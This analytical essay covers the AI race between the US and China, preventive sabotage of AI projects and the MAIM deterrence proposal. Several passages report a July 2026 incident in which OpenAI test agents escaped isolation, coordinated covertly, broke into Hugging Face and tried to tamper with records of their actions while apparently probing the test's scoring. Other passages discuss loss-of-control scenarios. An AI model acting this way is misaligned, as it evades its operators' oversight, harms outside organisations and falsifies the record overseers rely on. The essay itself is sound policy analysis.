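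Averages can also hide the skills that matter most in a conflict. CAISI and the British institute tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, on tasks that included turning known software flaws into working attacks. It did better than GLM-5.2, an earlier Chinese model, but far worse than the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

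The relative positions of Chinese and American AI change quickly. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). By late November, the United States had tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that China's lag could grow to nine months as a result, if American companies also stopped rivals from copying their models.

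The lag seems to be between four and eight months, based on the evidence up to the autumn. In the growth example, a four-month lag would become a 17-fold gap by month 17, and an eight-month lag would become a gap of about 60-fold.

### Copying and theft

Followers catch up partly by distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers. The Korea Times reported that on 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese developers of using distillation to extract capabilities from advanced American models. Methods also spread through publications, staff who change employers, and open-weight models. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Leads between individual companies are also short. GPT-4 held first place on Epoch's index for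 about a year after March 2023, but no model since has held it for much more than three months.

Much of this catching up depends on companies releasing their models. A rival can't distil a model it can't query, and companies use their research systems internally before releasing them. During an acceleration, a developer might keep its best systems to itself for months. The gap between released models could then look steady while the gap between developers' best systems widened.

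A follower can steal from the leader even if the leader releases nothing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale, where a company at the top level could withstand the highest-priority operations of the best-resourced states. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and reaching level four or five would take far longer than a few months. In the growth example, a theft that cut the follower's lag from six months to one would leave it behind by a factor of less than 3 at month 17, instead of 35.

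That calculation again assumes that the follower has as many chips as the leader and the skill to carry on the research alone. A thief with fewer chips would start to fall behind again and have to keep stealing. Still, theft seems the best reason to doubt that an acceleration would leave one state far ahead for long. A government that expected an acceleration could make theft harder by spending heavily on security well before it began.

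### From better software to better weapons

Hendrycks and colleagues divide the military advantages that AI might bring into two tiers. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its opponents even though their nuclear weapons would still deter an attack on their survival. Examples include a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, new devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and advanced drones. A "strategic monopoly", which might come from much better submarine detection or missile defence, would overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals at the mercy of one state.

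Nobody knows how hard most of these weapons would be to build. In March 2025, Jim Mitre of RAND raised the possibility of "a decisive wonder weapon" before a US Senate committee (The Washington Times, 2025). Hendrycks and colleagues argue that superintelligence would speed up all military innovation, and that its sole owner might overwhelm rivals as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because much of the conquistadors' advantage came from smallpox and large numbers of local allies.

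Most new weapons also need factories, materials and tests. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite historical work by Ding and Dafoe, who looked at earlier technologies that were useful across the whole economy and think it rather unlikely that a state could quickly turn AI advances into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, and progress in robotics is too slow for AI to multiply them quickly. Chan and colleagues accept that even superhuman systems might not speed up technology much, because experiments and new supply chains take time.

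Slow production helps the follower. Suppose the leader's AI designs a network of undersea sensors that takes three years to build. A follower six months behind will have AI that can produce the same design six months later, leaving two and a half years before the leader's network is finished to work on a copy or a way around it. The leader will have better designs by then, but it can't build them any faster. Its advantage in deployed weapons could therefore stay close to six months even as the gap in software grew enormously.

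This argument is weaker for weapons that need little manufacturing. A cyberweapon is entirely software. An engineered virus spreads by itself, whereas companies have to make a vaccine and clinics have to give it to people one at a time.

Cyberattacks have so far done much less in war than theorists expected. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, a RAND paper (Sulmeyer, 2026), attributes this to the difficulty of predicting an operation's effects, working within complicated secrecy rules and finding enough experts. The think tank CNAS (2025) gives Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as an example. Many analysts expected a sweeping cyber offensive, but cyberattacks played a fairly modest part because sophisticated ones take months of planning and thousands of hours of work.

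Sulmeyer expects AI to help mainly by easing the shortage of experts. A state with millions of automated researchers could assign some of them to breaking into foreign networks and prepare thousands of operations at once. A small-scale example occurred by accident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working in isolation on cyber tests coordinated with one another, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

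But more hackers would not make the effects of an attack much easier to predict. A general who can't tell whether a power grid will stay down for an hour or a month can't plan an invasion around it. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix flaws, though many organisations are slow to install the fixes. Cyber operations still look like the area where a research lead would turn into military power soonest, and on present evidence that power would be below the nuclear level.

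### Chips that do the work of labour

States have traditionally drawn their power from large populations and wealth. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI could change this by turning capital into labour, because enough capable AI agents could do the work of a skilled workforce. A country's economic weight would then depend on how good its AI systems were and how many chips it had to run them.

An advantage in software multiplies an advantage in chips. If software improvements reduce the computing power each AI worker needs, a 35-fold advantage in software lets the leader run 35 times as many workers on the same number of chips. The United States would probably also have more chips, because private investment in AI was $285.9 billion there and $12.4 billion in China, according to the Stanford index. A follower with fewer chips would also do research more slowly, so the six-month lag would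 grow.

But AI workers need machines and energy to work with. The same index shows China installing industrial robots at nine times the American rate and leading in energy infrastructure. In written testimony to a US House committee, Kyle Chan said that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through manufacturing, health care and government and are not aiming for AGI. If he is right, China might fall further behind in automated research than the growth example suggests and still get more economic value from slightly older models, at least until the leader's systems could design and run factories of their own.

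AI labour could also shift power inside a state. A leader who wants to break the law normally needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. Chan and colleagues warn that automating important state functions would reduce the number of people whose cooperation a leader needs. They also worry about a small group, such as a president's staff or the managers of an AI company, having sole or secret access to the best systems. Such a group might use them to win over key decision-makers one at a time, or to outmanoeuvre courts and legislatures that lacked comparable systems. Hendrycks and colleagues add that AI surveillance could make a totalitarian government almost impossible to remove. Wider access to similar systems would reduce the danger, so the diffusion that erodes a state's lead over its rivals may also protect its citizens. Chan and colleagues suggest giving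 each branch of government AI tools for checking the others, and requiring AI systems to follow the law.

### Nuclear deterrence

To hold a strategic monopoly, a state would have to be safe from nuclear retaliation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe three ways AI could weaken nuclear deterrence, besides giving rivals a reason to start a preventive war.

One way a research lead could shift power is through autonomous weapons. Large numbers of small drones could do serious damage without clearly crossing the line at which a state would consider using nuclear weapons. The victim might eventually threaten military force to stop the attacks, and the conflict could then escalate. Fast autonomous weapons might also destroy the other side's command centres or nuclear weapons before it could respond.

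A research lead could also improve a country's intelligence on where an opponent's missiles and submarines are, although an attacker would still have to find almost all of them. Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea and the attacker has a 90% chance of finding and sinking each one. If these chances are independent, the attacker has only a 35% chance of sinking all ten. Even at 99% each, there is about a 10% chance that at least one submarine survives, and a single submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy many cities.

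The chances of finding each submarine might not be independent, because one new detection method could expose the whole fleet. But one good countermeasure could also hide the whole fleet again, and the defender could add decoys or keep more submarines at sea. Missile silos are easy to find but hard to destroy, and the attacker would have to hit them before the other side could launch. These obstacles make a strategic monopoly far harder to reach than subnuclear dominance, even with a very large lead in software.

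Command systems may be an easier target, since surviving missiles are useless if nobody can send the order to fire them. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) warns that the American move from older analogue equipment to digital systems brings speed and resilience but also new vulnerabilities to cyber and electronic attack. A lead in cyber operations might therefore affect the nuclear balance without any new hardware. The difficulty of predicting effects matters most here, because an attacker couldn't rehearse against the real system and would risk retaliation against its own cities if the first attempt failed.

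The third route is through military decisions. AI advice could shorten the time leaders have to think, and an opponent might find ways to manipulate that advice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite 2024 experiments by Rivera and colleagues in which language models tended towards nuclear escalation. Those models are now old, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that well-trained systems might make more reliable decisions than people.

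AI could make nuclear war more likely even if no state gained a strategic monopoly. A government that believed a rival could find its submarines would have the same reasons to put its forces on higher alert whether or not the belief was true.

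## Why a rival might act before the lead is decisive

A state that expects a rival to become much stronger may decide to act while it still can. It might do so even if the rival has threatened nobody and both governments know that a fight would leave them both worse off.

### The commitment problem

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why governments fight when war destroys lives and money. Two governments that could roughly foresee how a war would end should both prefer to agree on that result beforehand and avoid the fighting. They may fail to agree because governments bluff about their strength. They may also fail because of the commitment problem, which applies even when nobody is bluffing. A state that is growing stronger can't bind itself not to use its future strength, so its weaker neighbour can't rely on any deal they make today.

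Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that a commitment problem leads to war when power shifts quickly and by a large amount. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 a year for two years. If they fight, each loses 10, and the winner takes everything from then on. The declining state has a 70% chance of winning this year but only 10% next year.

If the declining state fights now, it can expect 70% of 200, minus 10, which is 130. If it waits, the rising state could expect 80 from a war next year (90% of 100, minus 10), so the rising state would concede at most 20 then. Even if the rising state gives up the whole 100 this year, the declining state gets at most 120 and does better by fighting. A deal that gave the declining state 140 and the rising state 60 would be better than war for both. But the rising state would have to hand over at least 40 next year, when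 the declining state could no longer force it to.

A slower shift removes the problem. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 60%, it could still expect 50 from a war next year, and a concession of 80 this year would be enough to keep the peace.

An accelerating research lead could shift power quickly, provided that better software turned into power over other states. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could reassure rivals in that situation, and they identify two difficulties. One is that a penalty large enough to hold a government to its word today may look trivial once AI has made that government far richer and stronger. The other is that intentions change. A new president may want different things, and so may the same president once dominance is within reach.

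Public promises of restraint would help less than usual. Leaders normally keep such promises partly because breaking them damages their reputation, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if doing so made the country stronger. Patell and Guest also consider steps that would make it very hard for the United States to exploit its advantage, though some depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. They still think restraint could work, because a rival would be unsure whether a decisive advantage was possible, whether the United States was about to gain one, and whether it would use it. Reassurance would only have to lower the rival's fear below the level that would lead it to attack.

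Fearon himself doubts that AI will shift power far enough to justify an attack. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he compares a crisis between nuclear states to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can win if it cares more about the outcome. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with America's, yet its nuclear weapons protect it from invasion, and the United States has failed to pressure it into giving them up. If Fearon is right, even a very large AI lead would not threaten a nuclear rival's survival, and the declining state in Powell's model would have much less to fear.

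But leaders act on what they believe, so a government could start a war over a weapon that would never have worked. In the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that expectations about AI matter more for stability than the actual pace of progress.

### A danger that doesn't depend on hostile intent

A rival might also act because it fears that the leading state will lose control of its own systems. Chan and colleagues describe how automated research could make this more likely. As people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice problems and gradually lose the expertise to fix them. A faulty system might also corrupt the training of its successors. Hendrycks and colleagues go further and call loss of control "highly likely and the default" if anyone starts a recursion at full speed with today's safeguards. They give no calculation, and experts disagree widely about how hard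 such systems would be to control.

Promises of peaceful intent do not reduce this danger. But it would also threaten the leading government, giving that government its own reason to stop, even though it might welcome dominance over its rivals.

The leading government might still accept more risk than other countries would like. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives the example of an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. A third country would bear the same 10% risk and might gain nothing from an American victory. Hendrycks and colleagues contrast such odds with the limit physicist Arthur Compton set during the Manhattan Project, when he would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance that the first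 atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case so far of AI agents escaping their operators' limits. According to Chan and colleagues, about 1,200 agents were taking part in OpenAI's cyber tests. They coordinated through a makeshift message board, broke in to obtain private information and tried to tamper with records of their actions. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack took place on 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR found that about 700 agents took part and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

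A large group of agents did break out and cooperate, and their operator took a week to realise it. But their apparent aim was narrow, and OpenAI moved to contain them once it knew. Chan and colleagues say that more capable agents might keep running beyond their operators' reach, as a lasting network that people struggle to shut down. The incident is good evidence that current safeguards can fail, but much weaker evidence about the chance of a catastrophe. A foreign government might worry most about the week's delay, because it suggests that even honest assurances from a company can be wrong.

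### A rule for when to act

A simple formula brings the two fears together. Let p be the chance that the leading state will dominate its rival, and D the rival's loss if that happens. Let q be the chance that the leader loses control, and L the rival's loss in that case. If the rival does nothing, it expects to lose pD + qL. Sabotage removes that danger with probability s, but brings an expected cost W from retaliation. The rival gains by acting when

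s(pD + qL) > W

With illustrative values of D = L = 100, p = 0.3, q = 0.1 and s = 0.5, the left-hand side is 0.5 × (30 + 10) = 20, so the state acts if W is below 20. If the state would lose 200 on the same scale in a nuclear war, a 10% chance that sabotage would lead to one is enough to raise W to 20.

The formula shows how much reassurance can achieve. In it, p is the product of three probabilities, one for each of Patell and Guest's doubts. For example, a 75% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, an 80% chance that the leader will get it and a 50% chance that the leader will use it against the rival give p = 0.3. A promise that halved the last probability would cut p to 0.15 and lower the threshold from 20 to 12.5. Even a promise the rival fully believed would leave the threshold at 5, because it would not affect q.

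The choice of weapon also matters. Suppose a covert cyberattack has only a 10% chance of removing the danger, but an expected cost of 2. The left-hand side is then 4, so the attack is worthwhile. Bombing with a 50% chance of success and an expected cost of 30 is not worthwhile. A government following this rule would therefore try covert sabotage long before it considered bombing.

Waiting changes every term, and some of the changes favour peace. In the table, the rival's expected cost of retaliation starts at 18.

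| Term | Today | A year later | Why it might change |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, chance of domination | 0.3 | 0.5 | The lead grows, or its military uses become clearer |
| q, chance of lost control | 0.1 | 0.2 | The leader runs more capable systems with less supervision |
| s, chance that sabotage works | 0.5 | 0.25 | The leader spreads out its chips and improves its security |
| W, cost of retaliation | 18 | 25 | The leader can do more damage in return |
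| s(pD + qL) | 20 | 17.5 | |

D and L stay at 100 here, though they could also rise if more capable systems could do more harm. The danger grows from 40 to 70, yet the rival would act today and hold back a year later. The rival acts because it expects to lose the option, which is another form of the commitment problem. But s could instead rise if better intelligence helped the rival identify exactly what to attack, and q could fall with progress in safety research.

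A rival can also learn by waiting. Suppose that after a year it will learn, with equal chances, that p is 0.6 or zero, while q remains 0.1 and W remains 18. Acting now has an expected gain of 2. If s stays at 0.5, waiting is better. Half the time the rival learns that the threat is real and gains 17 by acting, and half the time it avoids a pointless attack, for an average gain of 8.5. If s will fall to 0.25, the expected gain from waiting is zero, so acting now is better. Waiting is better only if s will stay above about 0.31. These calculations leave out the chance that the disaster happens during the year, which an intelligence explosion could make substantial.

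Sarah Kreps, in the same collection as Fearon and Mueller, sees the long period of uncertainty before AGI as the main danger and argues that a faster and more open race might be safer. In the example above, though, openness prevents an attack only if the truth is reassuring.

One weakness of the rule is that it treats s as the chance of ending the danger for good. Most sabotage would only delay a project, so s may be much smaller than the chance of wrecking a data centre. The rule also leaves out negotiation. A government that could get most of what it wanted through an agreement would have less reason to attack, even if the inequality held.

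### The case against an American "Manhattan Project"

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose the idea and use a decision tree to show how a similar project to build superintelligence might turn out.

China first decides whether to sabotage the American project. If it does, the result is escalation. If it doesn't, one of the two countries pulls ahead. If that country loses control of its automated research, the outcome is human extinction. If it keeps control and builds a superweapon, it defeats the other. If the United States pulls ahead and keeps control but doesn't get a superweapon, the result is again escalation, because China has seen it bid for a monopoly on power and is still strong enough to respond.

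The United States would get the outcome it wanted only if it avoided sabotage, won the race, kept control and found a superweapon. If each had a 70% chance, all four would happen only 24% of the time. Hendrycks and colleagues give no probabilities, and the tree leaves out some plausible branches, such as China stealing the results or the two governments agreeing to stop partway through. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let American companies find the way and then follow closely behind.

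Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind a US race to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. People who favor racing assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They also assume that states understand this and put their survival first, since otherwise there would be no foreign project to beat. But if China understood this and put its survival first, it would see the American project as a threat to its existence and have reason to attack it. The decisive advantage would also make any loss of control worse, because an escaped system could overpower whole armies. And whoever controlled the system inside the United States could overwhelm Congress and the courts as easily as foreign enemies.

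Better security doesn't solve the problem. If China can steal the research, it can keep up, and the United States gains little from racing. If it can't, its remaining option is force. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might race without a serious risk of war, and reject all three. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have no rival to race. The United States might hide the project, but the data centres and power use would be hard to conceal. Or China might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side would have time for safety.

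This argument works best against someone who is certain of both assumptions. A more cautious supporter of racing might think a decisive advantage is fairly likely but expect Beijing to think it unlikely. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think policymakers may well dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it. That would lower the risk of war for a while, but the evidence might then arrive suddenly, while the lead was growing fast.

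Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does too. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that the other will.

That figure is low because winning alone is worth only 2. If it were worth 9, each state would need to be more than 50% sure of the other's restraint. If it were worth more than 10, each would race whatever the other did, which is the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing often have in mind. Katzke and Futerman set the value low because they expect even the winner to face war, lost control or tyranny. A government that trusted its engineers to keep control and its constitution to prevent tyranny would set it higher.

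Other models of the race are less hopeful. One from RAND suggests that incentives will keep favouring speed until governments design ways to coordinate, based on a shared understanding of the risks. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that cooperation could become possible once the model includes dangers such as misuse and loss of control. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how bad leaders think those dangers are.

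### What states have done before

Nuclear programmes offer the closest historical comparison. President Kennedy was worried enough about China's programme that in July 1963 his envoy in Moscow sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about joint action or Soviet consent to an American strike. Khrushchev showed no interest. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation, and China tested one a month later. Some American officials had argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risk. In the terms of the rule, p was low and W was high. In 1969 Soviet officials asked how Washington would react to a Soviet strike on China's nuclear sites, but they did not attack either.

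Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something apparently harmless. They cite the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as a counter-example, since the United States risked nuclear war rather than accept Soviet missiles in Cuba. Even then, Kennedy chose a naval blockade over the air strikes that some advisers wanted. He also had photographs of the weapons, whereas a data centre running automated AI researchers would look much like one serving customers.

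States have been bolder against countries without nuclear weapons. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor from the air in June 1981. Using Iraqi sources, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower technical route but also led Saddam Hussein to start a secret weapons programme. A decade later, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Israel's 2007 attack on a suspected reactor in Syria seems to have worked better, since Syria is not known to have rebuilt it.

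Most analysts attribute the Stuxnet worm to the United States and Israel. It probably destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, in 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them fairly quickly and went on to enrich more uranium than before. But Stuxnet caused no war, which fits the idea that states will try a low-risk weapon even when its benefits are modest.

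In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, and a ceasefire followed after 12 days. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's programme at a few months, while the Pentagon's estimate in July was closer to one or two years. The strikes did far more damage than Stuxnet, but Iran then stopped cooperating with UN inspectors, who could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

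These cases are too few to give a reliable rate, and some acts of sabotage may still be secret. Still, the known cases suggest that a government is much more likely to attack a weaker enemy than a nuclear equal. In a statistical study of attacks on nuclear programmes, Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps (2010) found that states were more likely to attack, or consider attacking, when they had fought the other country before and when that country's government was highly autocratic.

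Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), apply similar reasoning to AGI. The later version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, rates the overall probability of war as low, but finds an attack relatively more likely from a state trying to keep a monopoly on AGI than from one trying to prevent such a monopoly. In terms of the rule, a state that already had AGI might expect to suffer less from retaliation, so the leader could strike first at a follower about to catch up.

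A delay could also matter more in AI than in the nuclear cases. Setting back a bomb programme by two years may only postpone the problem, but a lead in AI may be only a few months, so a six-month setback could erase it. However, a state that lost its data centres to an attack might respond as Iraq did after Osirak, by starting again in secret and with more determination.

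## Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A state's leaders have a reason not to pursue superintelligence if they expect rivals to sabotage the attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues base their main proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), on this idea. They think a rough version of this standoff already exists and governments should make it safer instead of trying to escape it.

### From fear of a rival to stalemate

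Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state has two reasons to fear a rival's superintelligence. The rival could use it to dominate the state, or could lose control of it. Because either outcome would threaten the state's survival, they conclude that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities".

Their case also depends on large AI projects being easy to spy on and hard to protect. In a podcast interview for the legal publication Lawfare, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks said that no government could hide a trillion-dollar data centre in the desert from satellites, and that other countries would notice if several hundred leading researchers went missing. He described the United States as "basically an open book" on AI. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the largest data centres give off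 too much heat to be put underground easily, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Developers could fix some of these weaknesses, but doing so would slow their research.

Some critics doubt that governments have the foresight to prepare for sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies and military cyber units need little prompting, since their job already includes watching rivals' technology and preparing to disrupt it. That is a good answer about preparation, but to order an attack, a political leader would have to believe in the danger and accept the risk of retaliation.

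Hendrycks and colleagues infer from these premises that MAIM is "the default". Any state that bids for an AI monopoly has to assume that a rival will disable the project before it nears completion. They think this requires governments only to recognise the situation they are in, not to sign a treaty. They predict a stalemate that postpones superintelligence, along with the monopoly and much of the danger of losing control of it.

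Hendrycks says competition would continue in other areas, such as robotics, chips and drones. He also doesn't expect every dangerous capability to provoke sabotage. The superpowers would share an interest in keeping terrorists from using AI to make a biological weapon. AI that could find nuclear submarines would be much more likely to provoke sabotage, because it would threaten a superpower's ability to retaliate.

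The possible responses form what strategists call an escalation ladder, a series of steps of increasing severity:

1. espionage
2. covert sabotage
3. overt cyberattack
4. physical attack on data centres
5. wider hostilities, including threats to things that have nothing to do with AI

Hendrycks calls physical attacks "pretty needless" if states develop good enough options lower on the escalation ladder. Having several steps also gives the two governments time to negotiate between them, which an all-or-nothing threat would not.

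The word "mutual" fits the United States and China better than other states. A state with no large AI project has none for others to sabotage, so only the fear of ordinary retaliation restrains it. Hendrycks and Khoja have a related worry about Russia, which is that a country with a weak AI programme might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their best models.

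### Measures to keep the standoff stable

The nuclear standoff emerged as the superpowers built up their arsenals, but they had to work to keep it stable. Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM would also take work to keep stable, and they propose several measures to help.

One way to make deterrence more stable is for rival governments to share an understanding of the escalation ladder, the steps by which sabotage could become more severe. A government that mistakes a limited cyberattack on an AI project for the start of a war might respond as if it were at war. If both sides have discussed these steps beforehand, and each knows that the other is prepared to sabotage a dangerous project, the victim is more likely to recognize that the attack is limited. This works only with leaders who weigh consequences, so Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep large stocks of AI chips away from reckless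 regimes and extremist groups.

The most surprising proposal is that states should agree not to harden their largest data centres against attack. It is modelled on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited missile shields because they could encourage a first strike. Similarly, a state that began to fortify its data centres would appear to be preparing to race for superintelligence under their protection. A rival might then attack before the work was finished, and even a rumour of fortification could cause alarm.

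Protecting AI projects against only some kinds of sabotage could be worse than not protecting them at all. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missiles, a situation they consider dangerously unstable. In the earlier example of a rival's decision, a covert cyberattack was worthwhile, but bombing, with a 50% chance of success and an expected loss of 30, was not. Suppose better security removes the covert option and the danger then grows from 40 to 70, as it did after a year in that example. Bombing now has an expected benefit of 35, which exceeds the expected loss of 30, so it becomes the rival's only worthwhile move.

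The comparison with 1972 has limits. Missile defences depended on large radars and launch sites that satellites could see, so each government could check what the other was building. A satellite could also spot the excavation for an underground data centre, but not a company improving its computer security. Good computer security also keeps out criminals and terrorists, whereas a missile shield directly threatened the nuclear balance. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that security therefore has to be strong enough to keep AI systems from non-state groups but weak enough for governments to watch and sabotage each other's projects.

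Hendrycks thinks AI companies could be secure against terrorists but still vulnerable to superpowers, which are more skilled at sabotage. In his view, securing an American company against China would take many years and might mean dismissing its Chinese staff or requiring security clearances for everyone, which would make it much less competitive. That was a reasonable judgment of the companies in early 2025. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AI could make surveillance much more thorough, and so make covert sabotage harder. A company probably would not reject this protection just because it also worked against foreign governments.

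Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend building large data centres in remote places. They borrow the idea from "city avoidance", a nuclear policy of aiming at the enemy's military bases and sparing its cities. A data centre near a city may share its power supply, so an attack could also leave residents without electricity. They want remote sites to make the threat of sabotage more believable and less likely to lead to a wider war. A drawback is that a leader will find it easier to order an attack that endangers few people.

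Separating dangerous projects from ordinary services would protect the services. A rival that can't tell automated AI research from a chatbot service might attack both, or it might hold back from a justified attack because the attack would also hit hospitals and banks. But the same chips can do either job, and a company can move them from serving customers to research without any change visible from outside. Rivals would therefore need some form of inspection to trust the separation.

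With inspections, governments would also no longer have to depend on spies. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections, and that AI inspectors could eventually examine a project's code on site and report only whether it complied. Joint off-switches would go further by letting more than one state halt a dangerous project without breaking into or bombing it. Using a switch would be quicker and far less destructive than an attack, and governments could reverse the shutdown after a false alarm. However, any government that shared control of the switch could threaten to use it in a dispute unrelated to AI, such as a crisis over Taiwan.

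Hendrycks and Khoja say that the simplest forms of MAIM need no new treaty, while the more stable forms include verification and enforcement. A government can decide by itself to build data centres in the desert. It has much less reason to leave them exposed unless its rival does the same, so the rule against hardening them probably needs an agreement.

### Three strategies that Hendrycks and colleagues reject

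MAIM's appeal depends partly on what governments could do instead. Hendrycks and colleagues consider three other approaches and find all of them inadequate.

A hands-off strategy would leave AI companies free of government restrictions, allow sales of advanced chips to any buyer and let developers publish their most capable models. Supporters argue that rules would slow innovation and help China win, and that AI strengthens defenders more than attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the policy would give hostile states and terrorists dangerous tools. In the podcast by Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks also denies that defenders have the advantage, at least for cyberattacks on power grids and other critical infrastructure.

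Under a voluntary moratorium, developers would stop work either immediately or when tests found a hazardous ability, such as expert hacking. Hendrycks and colleagues object that armed forces want these very abilities. Each country would suspect the others of continuing in secret, and some would break the promise because nobody could check or enforce it. Hendrycks is equally doubtful that companies would restrain themselves, because he thinks competition largely determines their behaviour, above all the need to raise money for more computing power.

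These objections are strong against a moratorium that relies only on promises, but much weaker against an agreement with inspections and penalties. Hendrycks and Khoja later present MAIM as a way to reach such an agreement.

The third alternative is the monopoly strategy, in which one country tries to build superintelligence first, as in the American "Manhattan Project" that Hendrycks and colleagues oppose. They think it depends on the unrealistic assumption that rivals would accept permanent inferiority, or a risk of extinction, without trying to prevent it. Hendrycks also said in the interview that a plan to exploit a large American lead made more sense in 2024 than in March 2025, because Chinese developers had come much closer by then.

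### Nonproliferation, competitiveness and the end of the standoff

Deterrence is one of the strategy's three parts. It has little effect on terrorists, who may have no country or data centre to lose, so a second part, nonproliferation, aims to keep dangerous AI out of their hands. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* divides this into tracking advanced chips to prevent smuggling, guarding the weights of powerful models like classified information, and building safeguards into AI systems to detect and block malicious use. The third part, competitiveness, covers ways for a country to benefit from AI without seeking a monopoly. The proposals include using AI in the armed forces, making chips at home in case China invades Taiwan, writing clear laws for AI agents and softening the economic disruption from automation.

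Hendrycks and colleagues hope the standoff will eventually give way to cooperation. In their conclusion, they imagine states growing richer as ordinary AI spreads through the economy. Richer states that trade heavily with one another would have more to lose from conflict, and relations might improve. Governments could then begin a slow intelligence recursion under international supervision, accepting very little risk and agreeing in advance how to share the benefits, and this might eventually produce superintelligence. MAIM is therefore a plan to postpone superintelligence until states can build it together, and someone who thinks nobody should ever build it would have to reject that goal.

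They set no date for this change and no test of when relations are good enough. Meanwhile, software progress makes the standoff harder to maintain. If better methods cut the computing power needed for the same result by a factor of 500, a project that once required 100,000 chips would require only 200. It would be much easier to hide and would no longer need a huge data centre. Hendrycks and Khoja ask only that MAIM hold for "some years", until states can move to a form of deterrence they can verify.

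### The restatement of September 2025

Many early critics compared MAIM with mutual assured destruction (MAD) and concluded that it lacked the conditions for nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja replied in September 2025 that the nuclear comparison was mainly a teaching aid and that the argument for MAIM rests on the particular features of AI. They describe MAIM as preemption, which, unlike MAD, doesn't depend on retaliation.

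They compare this with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. That is a better model than MAD for what a saboteur would do, but a less reassuring one. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and the bombing of June 2025 delayed its programme without clearly ending it.

Preemption also changes how much attribution (identifying who carried out an attack) matters. A nuclear power that can't identify its attacker doesn't know whom to strike back at, so its threat of retaliation is a weaker deterrent. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM doesn't have this weakness, because a developer that expects its project to fail has less reason to start it, whoever causes the failure.

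This fits uneasily with their claim that early acts of sabotage can tell a rival that it has crossed a line. The rival would have to recognize that someone was sending a message, and preferably be able to talk to the sender. Sabotage that passed for an ordinary software fault would delay the developer but would not teach it to expect more. A state that wanted to deter would have to reveal enough for the other side to understand what had happened and why, which would also make retaliation easier.

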